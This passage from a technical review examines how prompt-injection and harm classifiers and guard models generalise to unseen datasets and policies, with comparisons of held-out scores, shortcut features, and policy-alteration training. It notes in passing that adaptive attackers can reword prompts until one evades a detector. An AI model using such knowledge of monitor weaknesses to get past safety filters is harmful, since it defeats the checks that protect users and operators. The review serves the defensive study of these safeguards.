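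He also gives a figure of 41.1 points when he adds BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in e-mails, tables and code. That figure can't come from the probe in his main results, which scored 63.1% on BIPIA as an unseen dataset and so could have lost at most 36.9 points there. It lost less on the other five datasets.

### Differences inside one category

AdvBench and HarmBench are not the only datasets of one category on which the probe's unseen scores differ widely.

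| Category | Highest accuracy, dataset unseen | Lowest accuracy, dataset unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | AdvBench, 90.8% | HarmBench, 42.8% |
| Indirect injections | InjecAgent, 98.9% | BIPIA, 63.1% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, 78.6% | yanismiraoui, 55.8% |

Differences within a category range from 23 to 48 points, while the three category averages are within 9 points of each other. An attack's category is therefore a poor guide to how well the probe will do on a new dataset in that category. Fomin concludes that format, style and structure matter a good deal, in addition to the method of attack. Language may also matter, since yanismiraoui is multilingual.

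These figures don't separate the effect of a dataset being unseen from the effect of it being hard, though. The paper doesn't report a seen score for any of the six datasets in the table, and HarmBench might be harder than AdvBench even for a probe trained on both.

The probe scored 63.1% on BIPIA, where a filter that flagged everything would score about 95% because about 95% of the prompts are harmful. The probe's AUC on BIPIA was 0.655, which is much closer to the 0.5 expected from random scores than to the 1.0 of perfect separation.

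### What a pooled AUC mixes together

AUC compares harmful prompts with benign ones, so it can't be computed separately for 11 of the 17 datasets, which have only one label. Fomin therefore pools all the held-out scores and computes a single AUC of 0.912.

The scores in that pool come from 17 differently trained classifiers, and a score of 0.4 can mean different things from different classifiers. Suppose one classifier gives its harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.8 and its benign prompts 0.6 and 0.5, while a second gives its harmful prompts 0.4 and 0.3 and its benign prompts 0.2 and 0.1. Each has an AUC of 1 on its own dataset. If we pool their scores, the harmful prompt scores higher in only 12 of the 16 pairs of harmful and benign prompts, so the AUC is 0.75.

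Cross-validation also pools scores, but its five classifiers train on nearly the same mixture of data, so their scales should hardly differ. Part of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from shifted scales, with the ranking within each dataset less damaged than the pooled figure suggests. One sign of such shifts is that the best threshold for F1 was 0.01 on deepset and 0.73 on jayavibhav. It was also 0.01 on BIPIA, but BIPIA has so few benign prompts that a very low threshold is almost certain to give the best F1.

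Pooling can also inflate a classifier's AUC. Most pairs in the pool combine prompts from different datasets, such as an attack hidden in tool output and a general-knowledge question, and many of these are easy to tell apart. On the six mixed datasets, the separate AUCs ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The pooled figure isn't an average of these, and the narrow interval beside it doesn't reflect differences between datasets.

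The pooled AUC is still of some use, because an operator with a single threshold for all traffic will suffer from shifted scales just as much as from poor ranking. But developers can often correct a shifted scale with a new threshold, whereas no threshold will help if harmful and benign prompts get the same scores.

### Does the probe rely on the source?

Fomin first checked whether the activations show which dataset a prompt came from. He trained a second classifier to predict the dataset from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, each of which is supposed to represent one concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. With the raw activations as input, it was right 89.1% of the time.

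So the texts contain cues to their source that a classifier could use. This is unsurprising, since an Enron e-mail is easy to tell from an AdvBench request. The presence of these cues doesn't show that the harm classifier uses them.

His second measure looks at the harm classifier's weights. If a feature is a real sign of an attack, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing from training. If it works only because of one dataset, its weight should collapse when that dataset goes. He defines the retention of feature j as

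r_j = minᵢ ( w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j )

where w_j is the weight of the feature in the classifier trained on everything, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing. The minimum picks out the dataset whose removal hurts the feature most. Here is an invented example with three datasets.

| | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
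| Feature 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |

Most of feature 2's weight comes from dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B.

The share of important features that depend on a single dataset varies greatly with the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. It also grows with the number of features examined, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. It would be safer to say that a substantial minority depend on a single dataset than to quote 28% as a property of the model.

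He divides the 14 shortcuts into two kinds. Eight fire about as often on harmful prompts as on benign ones and mainly identify a dataset. The other six fire at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts, so they look like real signs of an attack until the dataset they depend on is held out. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was held out. The division is sensitive to the cutoff. If the required ratio is 2 instead of 1.5, only one shortcut remains in the second group.

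Eleven of the 14 trace back to three datasets that contain only harmful prompts, which fits the idea that single-label datasets lead classifiers to learn shortcuts. But the retention measure can't rule out other explanations. If only one dataset contains a certain form of attack, a feature that correctly detects it will also lose its weight when that dataset is missing. And when several features carry much the same information, retraining can move weight from one to another without changing what the classifier detects.

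Fomin then removed all 14 shortcuts from the input, and the mean AUC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently made up for the loss, and he does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The result doesn't rule out other source cues, since he removed only 14 of 131,072 features and the rest could easily still identify the dataset. The rewriting experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that probes can depend on the style of a source, because it changed the text itself. But they trained their probes on only two datasets, so the dependence was probably stronger than it would be in a probe trained on 16.

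### Seven attempted fixes

Domain generalisation has standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the sources of its training data. Fomin tried seven such methods, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | What it does | Change under LODO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | penalises the classifier if a second network can guess the dataset from its internal features | +0.4 |
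| Subspace projection | deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best separate the datasets | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | gives each dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weights | does the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Category weights | balances the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | balances harmful and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing shortcuts | sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

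These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but all of them are far too small to matter much. Fomin describes his tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive. For adversarial training, he found no settings that both improved accuracy and gave stable results from run to run, and he leaves open whether such settings exist.

Of the methods that failed, subspace projection is the most informative. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by 0.02 points, so the 16 directions that identify datasets must also carry information about harm. Deleting those directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on llmail, a collection of e-mails with hidden instructions, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. In the original probe, 9.2% of the weight vector's norm lay in these directions, compared with about 0.4% for random ones.

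Fomin reads this as a partial overlap between signs of the source and signs of harm, and says it doesn't prove they are causally entangled. The benchmark would produce some overlap even in an ideal classifier. Most of its datasets are nearly all harmful or nearly all benign, so directions that separate the datasets will also tend to separate harmful from benign text. The fixes might do better on a benchmark in which each source supplies both labels, because the classifier could then learn what distinguishes harmful from benign text within a source.

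### Other tests on unseen datasets

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate their own company's detector on 16 public datasets, using LODO as one of several checks. They report that the detector scored far below average on one held-out dataset, ilion-bench, and attribute this to the dataset's role-playing structure. But the detector's F1 on ilion-bench was only 74.6% even in ordinary cross-validation, when it had trained on other examples from that dataset, compared with 97.4% overall. Much of the low held-out score may therefore reflect how hard the dataset is. Only a comparison of seen and unseen scores on ilion-bench would isolate the effect of holding it out. They also describe the mean LODO score as a bound on how much performance drops on unfamiliar text, but scores on individual datasets can fall below the mean, and the ilion-bench score is already well below it.

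Wang and colleagues ran a harsher test, training on a single pair of datasets and testing on others. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails and benign instructions from Alpaca caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. When another harmful dataset replaced BeaverTails, the figures were 15.2% and 7.5%. Fomin's probe on the same language model caught 90.8% and 42.8% after training on all the other datasets in his benchmark. The two set-ups differ in other ways, such as the type of classifier, but the comparison suggests that training on a wider range of sources helps a great deal, especially when one of them resembles the test set. Using a larger model didn't help here either, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one on both test sets.

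Other researchers use designs that need less compute. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reverses LODO by training a guard model on one dataset and testing it on the rest. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three datasets and uses three fixed test sets for the unseen score. A fixed split requires only one round of training, but the result depends on which datasets the researchers hold out. In Fomin's benchmark, the reported gap would have been 1.2 points with only safeguard held out and 25.4 points with only jayavibhav held out.

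Results for Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, show how much the choice of test set can matter. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the first version caught 71.4% of hidden instructions in Meta's own test set at an FPR of 1%. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran the same version on four other sets at the same FPR, and it caught between 1.5% and 36.0%.

Whether a dataset is unseen also depends on the classifier. Meta built a test set from sources outside its own detector's training data. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) explains that Meta reported no results for competitors on this set because it was tailored to be unfamiliar to that one detector. A competitor might have trained on the same datasets.

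Anyone testing a released detector has this problem, since they can't retrain it and often don't know what it was trained on. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, uses a weaker test. He sets each detector's threshold on one dataset, at a value that flags 1% of its benign prompts, and keeps it fixed on the others. The three detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. On instructions hidden in documents, they still missed at least 68% of attacks with a new threshold chosen for that data, so their scores ranked attacks poorly against benign text and a shift in scale wasn't the only problem. Biswas and Liu both cite Fomin's finding, Biswas in support of his approach. Neither disputes it or repeats the experiment, so the estimate of the gap's size still comes from one benchmark.

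LODO does not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. The people who wrote the held-out prompts had no access to the classifier, whereas an adaptive attacker can try different wordings on it until one gets through. A good average on a held-out dataset therefore offers little assurance against such an attacker. Fomin says that a classifier with a small gap may still be easy to evade.

### Why a held-out topic can cost so little

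Islam and Surdeanu's classifier lost almost nothing on three of its four held-out topics, while Fomin's probe lost 16 to 25 points on four of the six datasets with a seen score. This is probably because prompts on a new topic still share the source cues of a familiar dataset. The held-out prompts about violence had the same phrasing and format that the classifier had learned to associate with harm in WildGuardMix. When jayavibhav was held out, the training data still included jailbreaks from other datasets but lacked the cues specific to jayavibhav.

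The two experiments use different classifiers and metrics, so they can't settle the question. Liu made a closer comparison using a single detector, PIGuard, a public injection detector whose developers released its training data. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in that data. He also found most of InjecAgent's attack wordings, but only as short prompts, never inside tool output. He then tested PIGuard on BIPIA and on InjecAgent attacks he inserted into the tool output of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service environment. The figures are recall at an FPR of 1%.

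| Form of the input | Attack wordings seen in training | Attack wordings not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: BIPIA's e-mails, tables and code | 97.9% (includes some unseen wordings) | 95.1% |
| New: tool output in τ-bench | 52.1% | 55.8% |

New wordings made little difference in either row. Recall was about 40 points lower on the new form of input, even for attacks whose exact words PIGuard had seen. The rows use different attacks, and only nine InjecAgent wordings were unseen, so both the 40-point gap and the small differences within each row are approximate. But the pattern matches the contrast between held-out topics and held-out datasets.

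Horizon-Labs was the best detector in both of Liu's simulated tool environments, catching 82.2% of the attacks in one and all of them in the other. Its training data had no detectable overlap with either environment, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool responses, so the form of the attacks was familiar. A detector can therefore score well on an unseen dataset for the same reason it can score well on an unseen topic, which is that its training data contained something very similar.

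To separate the effect of an unseen topic from that of an unseen source, developers could remove the fraud prompts from WildGuardMix before training, then test the classifier on fraud prompts from WildGuardMix and from a collection that was never in training. They would then retrain with fraud restored and repeat both tests. This gives four scores for one classifier design, one for each combination of seen or unseen topic and source. The hardest case, a new topic from a new source, is also the one an operator faces when users start making requests on a topic that the training data doesn't cover.

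## Holding out a policy

A held-out dataset usually has its own rules about what counts as harmful, and those rules can cause part of the gap between a classifier's scores on seen and unseen datasets. Researchers hold out a policy by testing a classifier under written rules that were not used in its training.

### One prompt under two policies

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot, "I have £20,000 saved. Should I put all of it into your new property fund?" The correct label depends on the policy of whoever runs the chatbot.

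| Policy | What it forbids | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | violence, hate, self-harm, sexual content and help with crime | Benign |
| Bank's assistant | all of the above, and requests for personal investment advice | Harmful |

A classifier trained under the first policy will probably label the prompt benign. That label is correct for the general chatbot but a missed violation for the bank. If the classifier labeled 100 such prompts benign, its accuracy would be 100% under the chatbot's policy and 0% under the bank's.

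If the new policy is stricter than the old one, some prompts that were labeled benign are now labeled harmful, and an unchanged classifier loses recall because it misses them. Under a looser policy, its false-positive rate rises because it still flags prompts that are now labeled benign.

How to interpret a low score under new rules depends on the classifier's design. A linear probe never receives a written policy, so its labels don't change when the rules do, and its score partly measures how far the old and new rules agree. A guard model that takes the policy in its prompt does receive the new rules, so if it labels the property-fund question benign under the bank's policy, it has failed to apply one of them.

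### When datasets disagree about harm

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained several probes of Gemma-3-27B's activations on WildGuardMix and tested them on other collections, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. These are the linear probe's results on the two collections that include benign text.

| Test set | Harmful share | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
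| ToxicChat | about 7% | 78.7% | 12.5% | 32.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | about 31% | 85.4% | 32.6% | 54.1% |

The probe also caught 99% of 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, so it missed fairly little, but it flagged a lot of text labeled harmless in the test sets. A more complex probe, which also multiplies activations together, had the same problem to a lesser degree, with a precision of 44.4% on ToxicChat and 56.0% on OpenAI Moderation.

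Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to differing definitions of harm. They list six texts that their non-linear probes flagged but the test sets label harmless, including a request for bikini wallpapers and one for a love story in which the girl dies. They consider these flags reasonable. High recall with many false alarms is also to be expected when the test rules are looser than the training rules.

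On ToxicChat, though, most of the low precision comes from the class mix. If half of its prompts were harmful, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of 86%. Different definitions could explain why the probe flags 12.5% of the benign prompts, but that rate leads to a precision of 33% only because benign prompts are so common. The case that definitions explain the errors is stronger for OpenAI Moderation, where the probe flags a third of the benign texts. But many of those texts aren't prompts, so the unfamiliar format could cause some of the errors. The six examples are also hand-picked. To measure how much the definitions matter, someone would have to relabel a random sample of the false alarms under WildGuardMix's rules and count how many are then labeled harmful.

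Two datasets can use the same category name for different things. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of privacy violation, which means something different on social media than in a human resources department. They collected over 150 policy documents from eight domains, extracted more than 1,000 rules, and had language models write text that breaks each rule and similar text that complies with it.

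Llama Guard 4's F1 on this benchmark ranges from 5.3 on text based on the EU AI Act to 83.5 on cybersecurity. Llama Guard 2 scores 47.8 on the AI Act text and IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scores 67.9, so the text isn't impossible to classify. But Kang and colleagues don't compare each guard model with the language model it was built on. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from safety training on other rules and how much from the difficulty of the text.

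### The base model as a control

Liu and colleagues, the Bloomberg-led team that tested guard models under rules for financial services, compared five guard models with general instruction-following models. They paired each guard with a model of the same family and size that had no training as a guard, and gave both models the policy in their prompts.

For the seen score they used Aegis 2.0, because its twelve categories come from a widely used scheme by the industry group MLCommons. For the unseen score they used FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 prompts with eight categories, such as financial misconduct, confidential disclosure and defamation. If FinancialRisk is simply harder, the base model's score should fall too. Subtracting its fall from the guard's leaves an estimate of what the guard training cost:

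excess drop = (guard seen − guard unseen) − (base seen − base unseen)

For ShieldGemma-2B this is (0.84 − 0.65) − (0.82 − 0.81) = 0.18, or 18 points. Here are all five pairs, with the drops in points.

| Guard model | Guard's F1, seen → unseen | Drop | Base model's F1, seen → unseen | Drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 → 0.58 | 15 | 0.72 → 0.54 | 18 | −3 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 → 0.65 | 12 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 2 | 10 |
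| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 → 0.65 | 19 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 1 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 → 0.70 | 14 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 4 | 10 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 → 0.83 | 2 | 0.83 → 0.86 | −3 | 5 |

In four pairs, the guard's score fell more than its base model's, and those four guards also scored lower than their base models on FinancialRisk. Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models may overfit to the policies they were trained on.

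The smallest pair does not follow the pattern, but its base model is a poor control. Llama-3.2-1B has a recall of 98% on both test sets and a precision of 57% on Aegis 2.0 and 38% on FinancialRisk, so it flags nearly everything. The precision of a filter that flags everything equals the share of harmful prompts, p, and its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). That gives 0.73 when p is 57% and 0.55 when p is 38%, almost exactly this model's scores. Its 18-point drop in F1 therefore reflects the smaller share of harmful prompts in FinancialRisk, not how well the model applies a financial policy.

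The change in class mix also affects the guard models. If ShieldGemma-2B had kept the same recall and FPR, its F1 would still have been about 4 to 6 points lower on FinancialRisk than on Aegis 2.0.

Recall doesn't depend on the class mix, and the guard's recall fell more than its base model's in all five pairs, by 4 to 14 points. For ShieldGemma-2B the difference is 14 points, compared with 18 for F1. Its recall fell from 82% to 48%, while its base model's fell from 92% to 72%. The violations in FinancialRisk were therefore harder to catch, and the base model's F1 stayed level, at 0.82 and 0.81, only because its precision rose from 74% to 93%.

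The control has other weaknesses. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian check one category at a time, while the base models get the whole policy, so the models in a pair differ in more than their training. "Seen" is also a loose label. ShieldGemma's training covered four broad kinds of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech), and Aegis 2.0 also has a category for personal information, which fits none of them. Still, a gap that remains after subtracting the base model's drop is much better evidence than the raw gap.

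### Naming the broken rule

The same study had different results on a second task, in which the models had to name the violated categories. For this task, Liu and colleagues scored the models only on harmful prompts.

| Guard model | Guard's category F1, seen → unseen | Base model's category F1, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.32 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
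| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.47 → 0.19 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.66 → 0.59 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.58 → 0.43 |

On FinancialRisk, four of the five guards were better than their base models at identifying which rule a prompt breaks. Four guards, though not the same four, also had a more favorable change in score from seen to unseen than their base models. Guard training seems to have made the models worse at detecting violations of a new policy without generally making them worse at identifying the rule broken. The seen and unseen scores are hard to compare directly because the test sets have twelve and eight categories, but this difference is the same for each guard and its base model.

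The paper's text differs from its tables on these results. The text says Llama-Guard-3-8B's category F1 falls from 0.47 to 0.38, while the table shows a rise from 0.51 to 0.53. The text gives the same model's F1 for detecting violations as 0.76 and 0.62, while the table gives 0.77 and 0.65. All figures before this paragraph are from the tables.

The introduction mentions a drop of "more than 24 points in F1" from seen to unseen policies, without naming the model. No guard loses more than 19 points in F1 for detecting violations between Aegis 2.0 and FinancialRisk. Only Llama-Guard-3-1B has a drop that large in the tables, and only in category F1. Its score falls by 27 points between AILuminate, a second seen test set, and FinancialRisk, and by 24 or more between either seen set and Do-Not-Answer, which has both familiar and new categories. The figure comes from the weakest of the five guards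 on the harder task, so it isn't typical of the effect of changing a policy.

### Which rules the guard misses

Liu and colleagues also report the share of violations that each model missed in each FinancialRisk category. They find that models have the most trouble with the categories furthest from the training policies. These are the figures for Llama-Guard-3-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which can again serve as a control.

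| Category | Missed by the guard | Missed by the base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate language | 73% | 0% | 73 |
| Defamation | 47% | 0% | 47 |
| Counterfactual narrative | 74% | 29% | 45 |
| Confidential disclosure | 61% | 30% | 31 |
| Financial services misconduct | 29% | 2% | 27 |
| Financial services impartiality | 63% | 39% | 24 |
| Social media headline risk | 20% | 1% | 19 |
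| Personal information | 23% | 13% | 10 |

Impartiality, confidential disclosure and counterfactual narrative have the highest average miss rates across the models. But the base model also misses more in these three categories than in any other, so they are probably difficult in themselves. Relative to the base model, the guard's two largest deficits are in inappropriate language and defamation, which don't require knowledge of finance.

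Llama Guard 3 may miss inappropriate language because Meta trained it on the MLCommons scheme, which has no category for such language. Swearing on its own would then have been benign in training, and the guard may have kept treating it that way when the new policy forbade it. Defamation is harder to explain, because it is one of the MLCommons categories. FinancialRisk may define it differently, in which case the guard might be applying the old definition. The base model flags somewhat more benign prompts than the guard, but not nearly enough to account for these differences, since the two models have almost the same precision on FinancialRisk (80% and 79%).

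### Training on altered policies

A guard model trained with only one policy can learn the labels without using the policy text. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this with Augmented Policy Training, which varies the policy between training examples. They started with the 24,096 training prompts of Aegis 2.0 and added a second copy of each prompt with the policy altered in one of two ways.

- Category deletion removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. If the prompt is harmful, at least one category that it violates has to stay, so the label "unsafe" remains correct. This produced 16,344 copies.
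- Guideline editing turns a benign prompt into a violation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet either rewrites the definition of an existing category or adds a new one. In one example, a request for a list of insulting words becomes harmful once the harassment category forbids supplying such lists. This produced 7,752 copies, and 4,788 of them have a new category.

Guideline editing puts the same prompt in the training data twice, once labeled benign and once labeled harmful. The model can't get both labels right from the prompt alone, so it has to use the policy.

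The team trained two small models this way and compared them with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning on Aegis 2.0 and without any fine-tuning.

| Model and training | F1, Aegis 2.0 | Precision, FinancialRisk | Recall, FinancialRisk | F1, FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untuned | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
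| Llama-3.2-1B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, untuned | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B, altered policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The three Gemma versions are a cleaner test of overfitting than the public guard models because they share a starting point and the fine-tuning data is known. Ordinary fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.87 on the seen policy but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.75 on the unseen one.

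Altered policies brought the unseen score back to 0.80, about where it was before any fine-tuning, and kept the gain on Aegis 2.0. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, recall rose from 0.61 to 0.81, but precision fell from 0.97 to 0.80. If a little under 40% of FinancialRisk is harmful, as the untuned Llama model's precision suggests, the false positive rate rose from about 1% to about 12%. An operator who can't tolerate false alarms might prefer the ordinary fine-tuned version despite its lower F1.

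The gain is larger for Llama-3.2-1B, whose score rises from 0.71 to 0.83, level with Granite-Guardian-8B. The improvement over the untuned score of 0.54 is less meaningful, because the untuned model flagged nearly everything.

On Do-Not-Answer, fine-tuning with altered policies raised Llama's recall from the 62% achieved with ordinary fine-tuning to 78%, but lowered Gemma's from 64% to 57%. Gemma's recall had been 74% with no fine-tuning. Llama's recall also rose from 94% to 99% on medical prompts and from 60% to 77% on regulatory prompts. None of these three collections contains benign prompts, so the gains could come from a greater tendency to flag any prompt.

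The effect on naming categories was larger. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama's category F1 on FinancialRisk from 0.19 to 0.02, while fine-tuning with altered policies raised it to 0.39. The models answer with a code, and S3 always means criminal planning in Aegis 2.0 but defamation in FinancialRisk. The ordinarily fine-tuned model had probably memorised the codes. Category deletion prevents this because renumbering the list changes the codes.

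Further runs with Llama-3.2-1B separate the parts of the method. All the scores are for detecting violations on FinancialRisk.

| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Duplicate examples | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled category order | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
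| Deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Duplicating the examples did not help, so the larger training set doesn't explain the improvement. Guideline editing alone made the model flag every harmful prompt and a large share of the benign ones. Every edited policy in training came with the label "unsafe", so a model could learn to treat unfamiliar policy wording as a reason to flag. Category deletion also pairs altered policies with benign prompts, and using both methods works better than using either alone.

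FinancialRisk was not fully unseen during this work. The team used 800 other prompts from it as validation data, alongside prompts from Aegis 2.0. The instructions to Claude also list financial services among the areas to consider when inventing new categories. The most common new categories were general, with manipulation making up about 30%, but some of the others may have resembled the test policy. A policy that the team used only once, at the end, would give a stricter test.

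### Deleting the rule that a prompt breaks

Neither alteration turns a harmful prompt into a benign one. Liu and colleagues avoided that change because a harmful prompt can break several rules at once, and a language model would find it hard to rewrite all of them reliably. Their models could therefore learn that a new rule may forbid a prompt without learning that the prompt may be allowed when a rule is missing.

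Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) test that second direction in *LPG*. They take samples that violate one or more rules on a list and delete only those rules, so each sample should now be labelled safe. The text doesn't change, so unfamiliar wording or a harder topic can't explain a wrong answer, as either could when the test moves from Aegis 2.0 to FinancialRisk. In ProGuard, by contrast, a harmful input still counts as unsafe after its category is removed from the list.

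| Model | Verdict changed to safe after deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with step-by-step reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard, a guard model built specifically to apply rules its user writes, did worst. When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe, so DynaGuard does respond to the presence of rules. When they removed only the relevant rule, DynaGuard mostly kept its verdict, which suggests that it had judged the text as generally bad rather than as a breach of that rule.

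The percentages are hard to compare exactly because the description doesn't specify whether a sample the model had already called safe counts as a change. If it did, a model that called everything safe would score 100%. The accuracy and F1 scores on what appears to be the same data imply that Qwen3-4B flagged at most about 30% of the violations under the full policy, so the 64% can't be the share of all violations that changed from unsafe to safe. It is more likely the share of the violations the model had initially flagged, in which case each model's figure would be based on a different set of samples.

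Li and colleagues take the result as a sign that guard training has eroded the ability to reason about policies. That agrees with the Bloomberg comparison, but DynaGuard-8B has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and isn't compared with its own base model here. The annotators may also have missed violations of the remaining rules in some samples, for which "unsafe" would still be the right label.

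The same researchers found that models also lose accuracy when only the order of the rules changes, although the order should make no difference. On another benchmark, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. The researchers' own guard model, LPG-4B, trains on varied policy lists and has to cite the rule that a text breaks. On a benchmark with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it reached an accuracy of 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

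An operator can run the deletion test without collecting any new text. The operator takes a set of prompts that each break exactly one rule of the policy and runs the guard model on them twice, with and without that rule. The share flagged in the first run is the recall. The share of those flagged prompts that are still flagged in the second run shows how often the guard ignores the change. Reporting both figures prevents a guard that calls everything safe from appearing to perform well.

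### Training on a benchmark's own policies

Another remedy is to add more policies to the training data, which Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried in a side experiment in *UNIGUARD*. Their guard model has 0.6 billion parameters and trains on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. The main version trains without custom policies. For the side experiment, they generated extra training data from the policies in the training split of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of agent logs paired with rules.

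| Test set | F1 without the added policies | F1 with them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.8 | 70.3 | +5.5 |
| DynaBench | 74.9 | 75.3 | +0.4 |
| ATBench | 66.4 | 66.5 | +0.1 |

DynaBench also tests custom policies, but different ones, and the added data hardly helped there. ATBench consists of agent logs without custom policies. Pham and colleagues expected the gain on PolicyGuardBench because its training and test policies come from the same domain. After such training, the 70.3 is no longer a score on an unseen policy in any strong sense, even if the training data contained no test examples.

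Specialised guard models show a similar pattern in the same study. PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-4B both take a policy as input, but neither performs equally well with every policy. PolicyGuard-4B, trained to detect policy violations in agent logs, has an F1 of 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and 72.0 on DynaBench. DynaGuard-4B, trained on user-written rules, has an F1 of 75.5 on DynaBench and 59.3 on PolicyGuardBench.

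However, these scores may depend more on format than on the policies. Pham and colleagues started from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which had an F1 of only 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench. Training it on rewritten cases, with no custom policies, raised that to 64.8. Some of the gain could come from flagging more logs of every kind, which F1 alone wouldn't reveal. But it is more than ten times the gain from adding the policies, which suggests that the original model failed mainly because it had never been trained on agent logs.

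## When a gap does not show a failure to generalise

A low unseen score can have causes unrelated to what the classifier learned. The unseen test set may contain a different share of harmful text, be harder, or cover something the classifier was never built to detect. The seen score may also be too high because the classifier trained on the test prompts.

### Accuracy depends on the class mix

Accuracy combines two rates. A classifier gets harmful prompts right at a rate equal to its recall, and benign prompts right at a rate of 1 − FPR. If harmful prompts make up a share p of the test set, then

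accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

The invented classifier from the opening section has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5%. When 10% of the prompts are harmful, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 93.5%. When 90% are harmful, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 81.5%. Accuracy drops by 12 points even though recall and FPR are unchanged.

The same formula gives the gap to expect from the class mix alone. If the harmful share is p₁ in the seen set and p₂ in the unseen set, and recall and FPR stay fixed, then

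seen accuracy − unseen accuracy = (p₂ − p₁) × (1 − FPR − recall)

In the example, the gap is 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.12, or 12 points. The gap grows with the difference between the two rates, so it is largest for classifiers that pass nearly all benign text and miss a lot of harmful text.

### Public prompts and new prompts

This matters for one of the largest gaps in the literature on guard models, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten released guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. Young suggests that the models may have overfitted to public benchmarks or even been trained on them, and recommends judging guard models mainly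 by their ability to generalise rather than by overall accuracy.

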